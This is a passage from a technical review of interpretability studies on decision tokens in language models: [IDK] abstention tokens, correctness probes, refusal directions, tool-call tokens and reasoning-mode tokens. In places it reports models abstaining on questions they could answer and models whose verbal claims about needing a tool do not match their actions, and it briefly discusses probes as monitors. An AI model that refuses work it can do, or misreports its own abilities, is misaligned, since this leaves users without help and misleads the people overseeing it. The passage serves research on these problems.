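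| 0.20 | Sydney, 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | Sydney, 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.04 | Sydney, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

"Sydney" has a target of zero whenever it is wrong, so training moves its probability partly to "Canberra" and partly to [IDK]. Cohen and colleagues call λ the "Uncertainty Factor", but it measures how far the correct token trails the top guess, which is closer to the size of the error than to the model's uncertainty. The last two rows show the difference. In the last row, the model has almost no idea of the answer, but [IDK] gets only 0.10. In the row above, the model is confidently wrong and [IDK] gets nearly the maximum.

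The model can prefer [IDK] even though the target for [IDK] never exceeds the target for the correct token, because the model often cannot distinguish between questions. Suppose ten obscure questions produce practically the same internal state, each has a different answer, and λ is 0.30 for all of them. The best single prediction is the average of the ten targets, which gives each answer 0.07 and [IDK] 0.30. The model therefore prefers [IDK] when its internal state does not determine the answer.

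A wrong guess about the next token of a web page is often not a factual error, because many continuations are acceptable. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest applying the [IDK] objective only to tokens such as names. The [IDK] token as trained probably reflects unpredictable wording as well as missing knowledge.

### Precision and recall

Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B this way on about a billion tokens and tested it on completing factual sentences. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of all questions that it answers correctly. The original model always answers, so its precision and recall are equal. The table also includes a simpler method that accepts the original model's answer only if the answer's first token has a high enough probability. All numbers are percentages, and the last column is recall divided by precision.

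| Test | Original model | Probability threshold: precision / recall | [IDK]: precision / recall | Questions answered with [IDK] available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1 | 60.0 / 40.0 | 71.1 / 40.6 | 57 |
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2 | 80.4 / 63.5 | 88.5 / 65.5 | 74 |
| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8 | 64.4 / 33.5 | 72.0 / 44.3 | 62 |
| TriviaQA | 52.0 | 70.4 / 41.1 | 72.5 / 52.0 | 72 |
| PopQA | 35.5 | 64.6 / 20.6 | 78.1 / 20.5 | 26 |

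With [IDK], the model lost no recall on TriviaQA, but it lost more than 40% of its correct answers on PopQA, which is more than the "minor" loss Cohen and colleagues describe. On PopQA, [IDK] had almost the same recall as the threshold on the original model's first-token probability but much higher precision, so the probability of [IDK] must carry information about errors that the first-token probability does not. Much of this information is also available without a special token. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and checks whether they agree in meaning, came close to [IDK] on every test except PopQA.

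Without the cap and the penalty, the model learned to predict [IDK] almost everywhere. Even with them, training failed on the two smallest models tested, which had 70 and 160 million parameters. Cohen and colleagues also read 200 of Mistral's failures and found that 16% were abstentions in ordinary words such as "unknown", which a log of [IDK] probabilities would miss.

Later designs place the token elsewhere or use a different label. *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (2024) trains a "confident" and an "unconfident" token on whether the model's own answer matched the reference. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) samples five answers to each training question and appends an "I don't know" token to the reference answer only if all five were wrong. Appending the token worked better than replacing the answer with it. On one test set of general questions, 92% of the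 model's answers with the token were wrong, compared with about 70% of all its answers. The token appeared on 11% of the correct answers. The fair comparison for a token after the answer is a probe applied at the end of the answer.

### Predicting success before the first token

A decision token that comes first in a response can be compared with what is decodable from the activations before the model writes anything. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 444 programming tasks and recorded its hidden state at the last token of each prompt. A linear probe on that state predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests, with a mean AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, and the probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from every dimension of the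 state.

However, length is a weak stand-in for difficulty, which Di Cicco did not control for. Suppose the tasks fall into three equal groups and the model passes 80% of the easy ones, 35% of the medium ones and 5% of the hard ones. The overall pass rate is then 40%, as in the experiment, and someone who knew only each task's group could predict success with an AUROC of 0.85. The probe may therefore have mainly detected how hard each task was, which a reader might also be able to tell from the prompt. The benchmark labels tasks by difficulty, so a simple way to check this would be to compute the AUROC within each difficulty level. The experiment also cut off every attempt at 1,024 tokens, so part of the signal could reflect how long a solution needs to be.

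Other results suggest that probes for correctness often add little to signals available without reading activations. For the code model Qwen2.5-Coder, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.677 for a probe and 0.703 for the log-probability of the finished code. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) probed a model after 48 tokens of reasoning, before it had stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct better than a word-based classifier of the same text did (AUROC 0.758 against 0.641), but it did not beat every text classifier.

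### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

"I don't know" can mean that the model would get the answer wrong or that the question has no answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) separated these cases in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROC values across the models. "Confidence" here means a small classifier trained on the probabilities of the model's answer.

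| Signal | Correct or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable question | Sound or false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | not reported | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Probe on the activations | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Words of the question alone | not reported | 0.87 | 0.59 |

Neither signal is consistently better at predicting correctness. Confidence did better in the two smallest models and the probe did better in the largest, with wide margins of error. The probe's large lead on answerability may partly reflect how the benchmark was built. Its unanswerable questions come from different sources and cover different topics than its answerable ones, so the words of the question alone are enough to score 0.87. The last column is a fairer test because all its questions come from the same online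 forum. The probe's lead over confidence is smaller there but still clear.

Wagner also found that the answerability probe scores wrongly answered questions much like correctly answered ones. This held even when Wagner excluded all wrongly answered questions from the probe's training data. An [IDK] token trained on the model's errors could therefore agree well with a correctness probe and poorly with an answerability probe. The poor agreement would not make the token unfaithful, because the two probes detect different things.

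### A refusal probe that detects a hedging opener

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* describes a probe that separates the coming refusals of Qwen3-1.7B from its wrong answers. Of 784 factual questions, the model answered 30% correctly and 51% wrongly, and refused 19%. Every refusal concerned events after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model never refused an obscure question about earlier events, although it got two thirds of those wrong. It seems to refuse when a question mentions a recent date, regardless of how likely it is to answer correctly, so the probe may be detecting recent dates rather than the model's knowledge that it lacks an answer.

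The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used only features of the prompt, so the activations contain some information about the coming refusal. But as described earlier, the probe's direction matches little more than the opening word "as". Steering strongly along this direction made the replies to 97% of 30 wrongly answered questions open with refusal words, but only 30% became refusals. The others opened with a hedge and then gave an answer. Inserting the opening word by hand, without changing the activations, produced refusals about equally often, so the direction apparently affects the reply through the first word.

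Pushing the other way turned 77% of 30 refusals into wrong answers, so the refusals had not replaced correct answers. Under the same push, the model still gave correct answers to most of the questions it normally answered correctly. A probe for correctness was at most 3 points more accurate than the prompt-only classifiers on these questions, so there is little evidence that this model has general self-knowledge.

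On PopQA questions, the correctness probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the best prompt-only classifier by 25 points, compared with 4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of Llama's lead remained when all refusals were excluded. One possible cause of the larger lead is that Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions they had answered confidently and wrongly, which resembles [IDK] training. Model size is an unlikely explanation, because a larger Qwen model showed almost the same small lead as the 1.7B one. But the two families differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of this training.

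### Knowledge refusals and safety refusals

In the comparison described earlier, Son and colleagues found that the directions for knowledge refusals and safety refusals overlap considerably. They scaled both directions to length one and split each into a shared part, along the line midway between them, and a remainder at right angles to that line. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the remainder a length of 0.32 to 0.39.

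These lengths follow from the cosine similarity given earlier, so they add no new information. If k and s are the scaled knowledge and safety directions, the remainders are (k − s)/2 and (s − k)/2. The "knowledge-specific" and "safety-specific" parts are therefore the same vector with opposite signs.

Son and colleagues used the logit lens on a fine-tuned Llama model to find which words' scores each part raised or lowered. The shared part raised "sorry" and "regret" and lowered "yes" and "sure". On the remaining axis, the knowledge end raised words such as "based" and "presently", and the safety end raised "legal", "illegal" and "privacy". The two kinds of refusal separated along this axis only in the last few layers.

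Adding either full direction made the models refuse prompts they would otherwise have answered. The effect was strong in the fine-tuned Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. Adding only the remainders changed the stated reason, so that the model cited missing information when pushed towards the knowledge end and safety when pushed towards the safety end. Son and colleagues illustrate this with a single matched pair of prompts, so it is unclear how reliably it works.

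If a model had both [IDK] and [refuse], the shared part would probably make both tokens more likely, and the odds between them would depend on the remaining axis. A high probability of [IDK] might then partly reflect a general tendency to decline. This prediction is tentative because Son and colleagues' knowledge refusals concern fictional or unsupported things, while [IDK] also covers ordinary questions that the model gets wrong.

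### Abstention and activations on the same questions

No published study appears to compare the probability of a trained [IDK] token with a probe on the same questions in the same model. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) came closest in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*. They trained correctness probes on the [IDK]-tuned Mistral but did not compare them with the token. They conclude that [IDK] training makes correctness easier to read from the activations, but their results for the best layer on each of 16 datasets do not support this. The probes' accuracy averages about 67% for the tuned model and 69% for the original. They also found that probes trained on different datasets often point in nearly perpendicular directions, so the result of a comparison with [IDK] could depend on which dataset was used to train the probe.

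Their definition of a correct answer would also cause a problem in such a comparison, because it counts any output that differs from the reference as wrong, including [IDK]. A probe trained on these labels could score well by predicting when the model will emit [IDK], which would make its agreement with the token circular. The tuned models are public, so a researcher could avoid this by blocking [IDK], scoring the model's best remaining answer, and comparing both the probe and the token's log-odds with that score. As with [refuse], the comparison also needs a text-only baseline and groups of similar cases, which here means questions of similar difficulty.

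For abstention in ordinary words, a direct comparison does exist. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, collected the tokens that open phrases such as "I don't know" and computed

margin = (highest logit among all other tokens) − (highest logit among abstention tokens)

A positive margin favours answering. In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.78. A small neural network that read selected activations reached 0.86 on the same questions.

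The network's inputs were the contributions of about 5% of the model's components (attention heads and MLP steps) to the margin. The margin is essentially the sum of every component's contribution, and summing them loses information. For example, contributions of +3 and −3 give the same total as two zeros. Training on labelled questions also gave the network an advantage, but this alone does not explain its lead, because a network given the same number of randomly chosen components reached only 0.76. On two new datasets, the first network was still more accurate than the margin in every model, by an average of 6.9 percentage points, compared with 12.2 on the original datasets.

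Nguyen and colleagues also explain why models answer questions that their activations mark as unanswerable. Components that push towards answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the margin. Removing the abstaining components turned more abstentions into answers than answers into abstentions, which is causal evidence that the margin depends on them.

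*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found no such unused information in Gemma 3 27B. The activations just before the answer to a multiple-choice question predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the model's calibrated confidence at 0.62. After the researchers accounted for two measures of confidence, any remaining information about correctness predicted abstention no better than chance (0.51). The model's abstentions therefore seem to follow its confidence. But the test was weak because the activations contained so little information about correctness. It also differed from the test by Nguyen and colleagues, which concerned answerability rather than correctness, and Wagner found that activations have no consistent advantage in predicting correctness.

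The wording of a prompt can also make a model abstain on questions it is able to answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" as a third option to true-or-false logic problems that all had a definite answer. Three commercial models abstained on 34.5% of them. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. A token can thus come to mean abstention because it is the only option besides true and false, without special training on the word.

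When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had abstained on. The researchers concluded that the abstentions reflect a bias and not an inability. This overstates the result, because guessing gives 50%. If a model knows the answer to a share k of these problems and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so 66% accuracy implies that k is about 0.32. On this estimate, the models could solve about a third of the problems they abstained on, and "Unknown" was accurate for the other two thirds.

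## Tool-call tokens and internal signs that a tool is needed

A model that cannot answer a question by itself may be able to use a tool instead of abstaining. Developers often give models tools such as a calculator, a search engine or a program that writes files. The prompt lists the tools, describes their inputs and explains the format of a call. To use a tool, the model writes a marker that opens the call, followed by the tool's name and inputs. The surrounding software detects the marker, runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model then continues writing.

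The marker that opens a tool call is a decision token. Qwen3, Mistral and Granite models each have their own reserved token for it, which we refer to as the call token. If the model answers without reasoning first, the call token normally comes first in the reply or not at all. Other set-ups use a fixed string, such as the opening of a structured record with a field for the tool's name. If a developer writes that string into the prompt, the model can no longer answer without calling a tool, and its next token only indicates which tool it picks.

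To turn the call token into a score, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, compared it with its strongest competitor at the decision position:

P(call) = p(call token) / (p(call token) + p(best other token)) = sigmoid(z_call − z_other)

This is the two-token formula from the first section, with the most probable other token in place of [respond]. If the system always picks the most probable token, the model calls a tool exactly when P(call) exceeds 0.5.

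A model needs a tool if it would fail the task without it. The call token can be compared with whether the model needs the tool, and with whether its activations contain information about that need. When a model fails to call a tool it needs, its activations may lack this information, or they may contain it but have no effect on the call token through it. The second case would resemble the models that recognise harm but do not refuse.

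### Measuring need by failure

Whether a tool is needed depends on the model as well as the task, since a multiplication that a small model gets wrong may be easy for a larger one. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore had each model try every task without tools, and labelled a task as needing a tool for that model if it failed. Cheng and colleagues used a stricter rule, running each model ten times without tools at a temperature of 0.7 and counting the tool as needed if any answer was wrong.

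Under the stricter rule, a model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 60% chance of answering correctly in all ten runs (0.95¹⁰), so the problem has a 40% chance of being labeled as needing a tool. The share of arithmetic problems with this label, averaged over four models, rose from 26% with five runs to 35% with fifteen. The label therefore depends on the chosen standard of reliability. Neither rule tests whether the tool would help, and this omission matters more for web searches than for calculators.

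### Reading need before the reply

Sun and colleagues built the When2Tool benchmark mainly from 15 kinds of task that take a single tool call. Each kind tests calculation, knowledge, or the ability to follow a procedure without losing track, and each has three levels of difficulty. For example, an easy knowledge question asks for the capital of France, while a hard one asks about an invented event that no training data could contain.

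A linear probe was trained on 900 tasks, using the states of all layers at the last position before the reply. On 2,250 new tasks, it separated those the model would fail from those it would solve with an AUROC of 0.89 in Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of six models, and up to 0.96 in the others. The models' internal states therefore contained information about whether they would solve a task before they began to reply.

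The models made poor use of this internal signal when calling tools. With no instruction about when to use tools, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks, and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482. Telling models to use tools sparingly reduced calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones. Sun and colleagues also told the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy then fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it often wrote that it would call a tool without then producing a valid call.

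They then used the probe to control the calls. If the probe's score is below a threshold, their system starts the reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool". Otherwise it starts the reply with a statement that the model needs a tool. The model then continues the reply but doesn't have to follow this opening sentence. At a threshold of 0.5, calls fell by 38% on average across the six models, and accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points.

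The average combines very different results from different models. Qwen3-4B made 38% fewer calls and lost 0.7 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.1-8B made 36% fewer and lost 9.8 points. The Llama models only partly followed the inserted sentence, and forcing the reply format controlled their calls better.

For Qwen3-4B, Sun and colleagues also tried choosing between the same inserted sentences using the probability of the call token instead of the probe's score. The table shows accuracy when each signal led to about 0.76 calls per task.

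| Signal that chose the sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the activations | 90.4% |
| Probability of "No" when asked whether it can solve the task without tools | 87.1% |
| Probability of the call token | 85.6% |

At the same number of calls, the call token was the worst predictor of which tasks needed a tool. This is direct evidence of weak informational agreement between the token and the model's internal representation of need, though in only one model. Part of the probe's advantage is unsurprising, because Sun and colleagues trained it on need labels from the same kinds of task, while the call token had no such training.

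The success of these sentences shows that the model follows the text it is given, as it does with an inserted [refuse]. It does not show that the model's internal signal that it needs a tool can cause a call.

Ordinary fine-tuning also failed to make the tool-call token depend on whether the model needed a tool. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 6,000 examples that called a tool only when the model could not solve the task on its own. Calls rose from 0.94 to 1.00 per task, and accuracy rose by less than one point. They note that a different training objective might work better.

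### Separate directions for need and action

Cheng and colleagues measured how often need and action disagree in four models, using 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator available and 817 TruthfulQA questions with a search tool. On arithmetic, need and action disagreed in 26.5% of cases in the best model and 54.0% in the worst. The range on TruthfulQA was narrower, from 30.8% to 41.8%. Their counts also show how often each model called the tool when it needed it and when it did not. All numbers in the table are percentages.

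| Model | Arithmetic: calls when needed / not needed | Arithmetic: disagreement | TruthfulQA: calls when needed / not needed | TruthfulQA: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76 / 45 | 41.7 | 32 / 18 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30 / 15 | 26.5 | 40 / 34 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26 / 14 | 38.5 | 43 / 21 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25 / 31 | 54.0 | 26 / 17 | 32.8 |

The calls are a poor indicator of whether a tool is needed. Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator less often on problems it could not reliably solve than on problems it could. In every case except Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, either always calling the tool or never calling it would have matched need more often than the model's own decisions did.

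However, some disagreements are not mistakes. Most of Qwen3-8B's disagreements on arithmetic are calls it did not need, and using a calculator for an easy sum is harmless unless calls are expensive. A model could represent that it can do the sum and still call the calculator because the prompt offers one. The call token would then accurately reflect what the model does but be a poor indicator of whether it needs the tool.

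Cheng and colleagues tested whether the models represent the need for a tool at all. They trained two linear probes at every layer and at each of the last 20 positions of the prompt, one to predict whether the model needs the tool and the other to predict whether it will call the tool. They scored both with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction and remains meaningful when one class is rare. The action probe scored above 0.4 across most layers and positions. The need probe also scored above 0.4 across much of the middle and late network on arithmetic, but in far fewer places on TruthfulQA, where it is hard to judge a question's difficulty from its wording.

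They then compared the directions of the two probes. The directions overlapped noticeably on arithmetic in the middle layers of the Qwen models, but became almost perpendicular in the late layers at the last position, where the model computes its first token. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern, and its final-layer cosine similarity was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

This geometry is easiest to interpret at the final layer, because the call token's logit there is a linear readout of the state. If the action probe's direction is close to the one that separates the call token from competing tokens, the state can move far along the need direction with almost no effect on P(call). The decision position would then contain information about need that doesn't contribute to the decision.

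The low similarity is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it partly reflects the behavioural mismatch. The table shows that need and action are only loosely related in the data, and probes trained on loosely related labels tend to have loosely related directions. The change between layers is more informative. The labels are the same at every layer, so they cannot by themselves explain why the directions overlap in the middle layers of the Qwen models and diverge near the output.

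A similar problem affects the claim that most errors arise between recognising the need and acting on it. Cheng and colleagues treated the need probe's last-layer prediction as the model's belief and traced each case from need to belief to action. In most mismatches between need and action, the probe's prediction was right and the action was wrong. But they had trained the probe to match the need labels, so if it is reasonably accurate, most errors will appear to arise between belief and action, whatever the model does internally.

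Their results on held-out cases are a better guide to how much information the activations contain about whether a tool is needed. They forced the call token whenever the probe predicted need and blocked it otherwise, so the remaining disagreement between needing a tool and calling one is the probe's error rate. In Qwen3-8B, disagreement fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on TruthfulQA. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 37.8% to 14.8% and from 28.7% to 15.9%. Never calling a tool would give error rates of roughly 14% and 26% for Qwen3-8B and 41% and 28% for Llama-3.1-8B, all higher than the probe's.

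Asking the models in words whether they needed a tool worked much worse. Cheng and colleagues had each model answer "yes" or "no" before it did the task. On arithmetic, the answers correlated with actual need at only 0.07 to 0.23, and Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to every TruthfulQA question. The models' later calls mostly matched their answers, probably because the answers were already in the context. Asking also changed whether the model called a tool in 18% to 49% of cases, so a model's answer about need may not describe what it does when it isn't asked.

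Steering provided causal evidence that the action direction influences the decision to call a tool. When need and action disagreed, pushing the activations along this direction corrected at least 94% of the decisions in seven of eight tests. In the eighth, inducing calls in Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, it corrected 66%. Cheng and colleagues did not steer along the need direction, reasoning that no output directly reveals what a model represents about need. The experiment would still have been useful, because a change in P(call) would show that the need direction can influence the call token.

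### A vector that switches calls on and off

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest causal evidence about the call token. They gave Qwen3-8B a file-writing tool and a programming task, and changed only the verb at the start of the request. The model calls the tool when asked to "write the function body" but gives an ordinary reply when asked to "discuss the function body". They kept 500 pairs of requests in which the verb had this effect, used 300 for the analysis and held out 200 for testing.

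For each held-out pair, they copied the state at the last position from the run that calls the tool into the run that does not. Copying the state that enters layer 24, out of 36 layers, produced a call in every case. The *tool-call vector* is the average difference between the two kinds of run at this point:

μ = mean(state after a verb that asks for action − state after a verb that asks for discussion)

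Adding μ to the state made the model call the tool on all 200 held-out requests for discussion, and subtracting it stopped the call on all 200 requests for action. These are the two kinds of intervention required in the first section. Adding μ raised the call token's average logit from 25.1 to 32.5, about the level for requests that normally lead to a call (32.3). In a separate test of neighbouring layers, a random vector of the same size induced calls on 19% of discussion requests at layer 24, compared with 100% for the fitted vector.

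The work also traces how the decision develops through the network.

| Stage in Qwen3-8B | Layers |
|---|---|
| A probe can tell the two kinds of verb apart (AUROC above 0.9) | From 1 |
| The difference along the tool-call vector builds up, mostly through MLP steps | 20–23 |
| Adding or subtracting the vector fully controls the call | 24 |
| The logit lens shows a clear preference for the call token | From 27 |
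| MLP steps write most strongly towards the call token | 33–35 |

The state that controls the call therefore forms a few layers before the call token becomes noticeably more likely. To check that the decision passes through this state, Gong and colleagues swapped the MLP outputs of layers 20 to 23 between paired runs. On the discussion requests, the swap raised the share of calls from 3% to 95%. Restoring only the component of the state along the tool-call vector brought the share down to 0%, while restoring everything except that component left it at 99.5%. So a single direction carried practically all of the swap's effect on the decision.

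The vector mostly reflects the suppression of a call the model would otherwise make. The prompt's instructions on how to format a call create a strong tendency to call the tool. With these instructions, the average probability of the call token was 0.85 for a neutral verb such as "handle" and 0.004 for a discussion verb. Without them, it was close to zero for both. Gong and colleagues split the MLP outputs into features and found that those opposing the call were more active after discussion verbs. Disabling five of these features raised the share of calls from 3.0% to 25.5%, while disabling five random ones from the same layers had no such effect.

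The decision also depends on which tool is available. The word "review" led to a call in 4% of cases when the tool wrote files, but in all 100 cases when the tool submitted reviews. The model apparently represents whether the tool can do what the request asks, and the call token depends on that representation.

The same vector worked outside the programming prompts, though less reliably. After Gong and colleagues adjusted its length, it switched every decision in tests with web search, database queries and email. In long customer-service conversations from the benchmark τ²-Bench, adding it caused a call at 70.0% of the points where Qwen3-8B would otherwise have written text, and subtracting it prevented 36.7% of calls. Random vectors of the same size changed at most 1.5% of these decisions.

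They repeated the work in six other models, computing a new vector for each, and again got strong control on the paired prompts. Results in the long conversations varied widely. The vector induced calls at only 7.5% of the points in Qwen3.5-4B but at 92% in Mistral-Small. In five of the six models, the preference for the call token appeared 8 to 19 layers before the layer where they intervened. In those models, the vector could therefore partly strengthen a preference already visible in the output, so the evidence for a separate earlier state is clearest in Qwen3-8B.

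These experiments show that an internal call state causally influences the call token, but they don't test need as Sun and colleagues or Cheng and colleagues define it. Changing "write" to "discuss" changes what the user wants, but not whether the model can do the task without help. The call state could reliably produce the call token even if need had no influence on the call state. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest something close to this, since their action direction controls the call and their need direction is nearly perpendicular to the action direction at the output.

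### How much the request alone gives away

As with the probe for code correctness, a probe for whether a model needs a tool may only detect how hard a task looks. Long arithmetic expressions have more digits and operators than short ones, and the hard tasks in When2Tool include trillion-scale sums and references to invented people and events. The probe may therefore not show that the model "knows" it needs a tool, which would mean that its activations contain some judgement of its own ability.

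Sun and colleagues partly address this by reporting results within each level of difficulty. On medium tasks alone, the probe's AUROC was 0.83 to 0.91, so it detects more than a task's difficulty level. But each level mixes 15 kinds of task. If a model fails most medium tasks that involve codes and solves most that involve dates, a probe that detects only the kind of task would also score well.

They also trained a probe for Qwen3-4B to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones and used it to control calls in the same way. At one comparable setting, accuracy was 82.2% with 0.47 calls per task, compared with 84.8% and 0.46 for the need probe. The need probe's slight advantage may not be a fair comparison, because it was trained on 900 examples that included medium tasks, while the difficulty probe was trained on 600 that did not. Sun and colleagues accept that this result does not rule out the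 need probe detecting surface signs of difficulty. Without retraining, the need probe reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.80 on six sets of ordinary factual questions, so whatever it detects is not specific to their benchmark.

A more direct control is a classifier that never sees the model's activations. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, a study of which tool a model picks rather than whether it needs one. They averaged the model's states over a few example requests for each tool, then matched each new request to the tool with the closest average. As the control, they did the same with vectors that a separate model, a small sentence encoder, produced from the request alone.

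| Test | Language model's state | Request-only encoder |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, a benchmark of function calls | 53–74% | 81% |
| MetaTool, with ten similar tools to choose from | 43–77% | 75% |
| MetaTool requests that resemble a wrong tool's description | 31–50% | 52% |

Each row of the table covers three instruction-tuned models. The encoder identified the correct tool about as well as the language models' states did, and often better. A probe may therefore decode the correct tool from a model's state just because the state contains the meaning of the request, so high accuracy is no reason to think the probe has found the model's own choice.

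Wu and colleagues also tested whether the internal signal reflects the model's own choice or only the request. They shuffled the list of tools, which sometimes changes a model's answer to the same request. A signal that depends only on the request cannot follow that change. In Gemma 3 4B, the readout from the last layer matched the model's answer under the same order 172 times and its answer under the other order 75 times, so it contained information about the model's own choice. Neither Qwen3-4B, with counts of 76 and 76, nor Llama-3.1-8B, with 92 and 80, met the standard they had set in advance. In a later analysis, Qwen3-4B met it at a middle layer when the prompt already included the opening of the answer.

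The states still influence the choice. Adding the difference between two tools' average states switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of pairs across eight models. In the last layer, this worked no better than raising the score of the first token of the tool's name. In the middle layers of the three models tested, it switched more calls than adding a direction built from the names' output vectors, so it must affect the choice before the output. So a state can help to cause a choice even when a probe on that state does no better than a reader of the request.

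Another of their results shows that a benchmark can make a signal look more predictive than it is. On BFCL, the gap between a request's two closest tools predicted wrong calls with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79. But nearly all the errors occurred on tool lists where at least two tools had example requests, and this property alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. Within those lists, the gap's AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.63.

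Neither Sun and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues appear to have tested how well the request text alone predicts whether a tool is needed. It would take little work to train a text classifier on the requests with the same labels and test it on the same held-out tasks. A stricter test would use tasks that one model solves and another fails. If each model's probe predicts its own model's failures on these tasks better than the other model's probe does, general difficulty cannot explain the result.

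In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) tested probes that use sparse autoencoder features to predict whether a tool is needed in multi-step tasks. The probes were far from reliable.

| Model | Steps tested | Steps that needed a tool but the probe missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1,993 | 267 of 1,027 | 225 of 966 | 75.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1,821 | 236 of 927 | 284 of 894 | 71.4% |

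Probes on the raw activations were more accurate on the same data, so some of these errors come from the conversion into features. The need labels also have a different meaning here, because a step counts as needing a tool if the dataset's reference solution calls one next, even if the model could have managed without it. The probe could therefore learn which situations usually involve a tool. Several of the features it relied on most in GPT-OSS respond to numbers and mathematical expressions, which is consistent with this possibility.

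On the held-out tasks, GPT-OSS skipped the tool on 34% of the steps that needed one. The probe flagged about 75% of these omissions, which is useful for a monitor. However, it also flagged 74% of all the steps that needed a tool, so its score was apparently about as high when the model was going to skip the call as when it was going to make it. This is consistent with the model representing the need for a tool but not acting on it, and also with the probe just recognising the kind of request. Tatsat and Shater's ablations cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they removed features from the probe's input and left the model's computation unchanged.

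### Two sums, from need to token

An invented example with two problems shows how the quantities are related. A model has a calculator available, and a researcher measures its need for the calculator by running it ten times without one, as Cheng and colleagues did.

| | 21 + 59 | 867 × 671 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without the calculator | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Need label | Not needed | Needed |
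| Need probe's score | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| Call token's logit minus the best other token's | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| P(call) | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| What the model does | Answers 80 | Answers 581,657 (correct: 581,757) |

Behavioural agreement holds for both problems, because P(call) is low and the model answers directly. Informational agreement with represented need fails, because the probe's score is much higher for the multiplication than for the addition, while P(call) is slightly lower. Someone monitoring only the call token would conclude that the model needed the calculator less for the multiplication, which it got wrong.

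Causal agreement depends on which internal signal the researcher changes. Suppose adding a tool-call vector raises the call token's logit by 7.4, the average rise in Qwen3-8B, and leaves the other token's logit unchanged. The logit difference for the multiplication becomes 5.4, P(call) rises to 0.995 and the model uses the calculator, so the token agrees causally with the call state. The researcher would then add the need direction to the run on 21 + 59. If the probe's score rises to 0.93 but P(call) stays at 0.27, the token does not depend on that direction, and causal agreement with represented need also fails. If P(call) rises too, and a random direction of the same size does not raise it, the need signal can influence the call but is normally too weak to change it.

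## Tokens that switch step-by-step reasoning on or off

A model that cannot solve a problem directly may still solve it by writing out its reasoning before it answers. In many current models, a *mode token* determines whether this happens. In hybrid models such as Qwen3, a user or developer imposes the mode through the prompt. Other models set the mode themselves by emitting the token at the start of the reply. Both are control tokens, but only a token the model emits itself is a decision token. An imposed token reflects the user's or developer's choice. Researchers can test whether the model follows it, but it carries no information about whether the model's own computation favours reasoning on that problem.

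### Training a model to choose

*Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to begin every reply with either a *think* token, followed by a long chain of reasoning, or a *short* token, followed by a concise answer.

The first training stage teaches the model what each token means. For every question, Fang and colleagues collected a long answer from the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and a short answer from a small mathematics model. They put the matching token in front of each answer and fine-tuned the model on both. Every question appears with both tokens, so the token does not depend on the question in these data.

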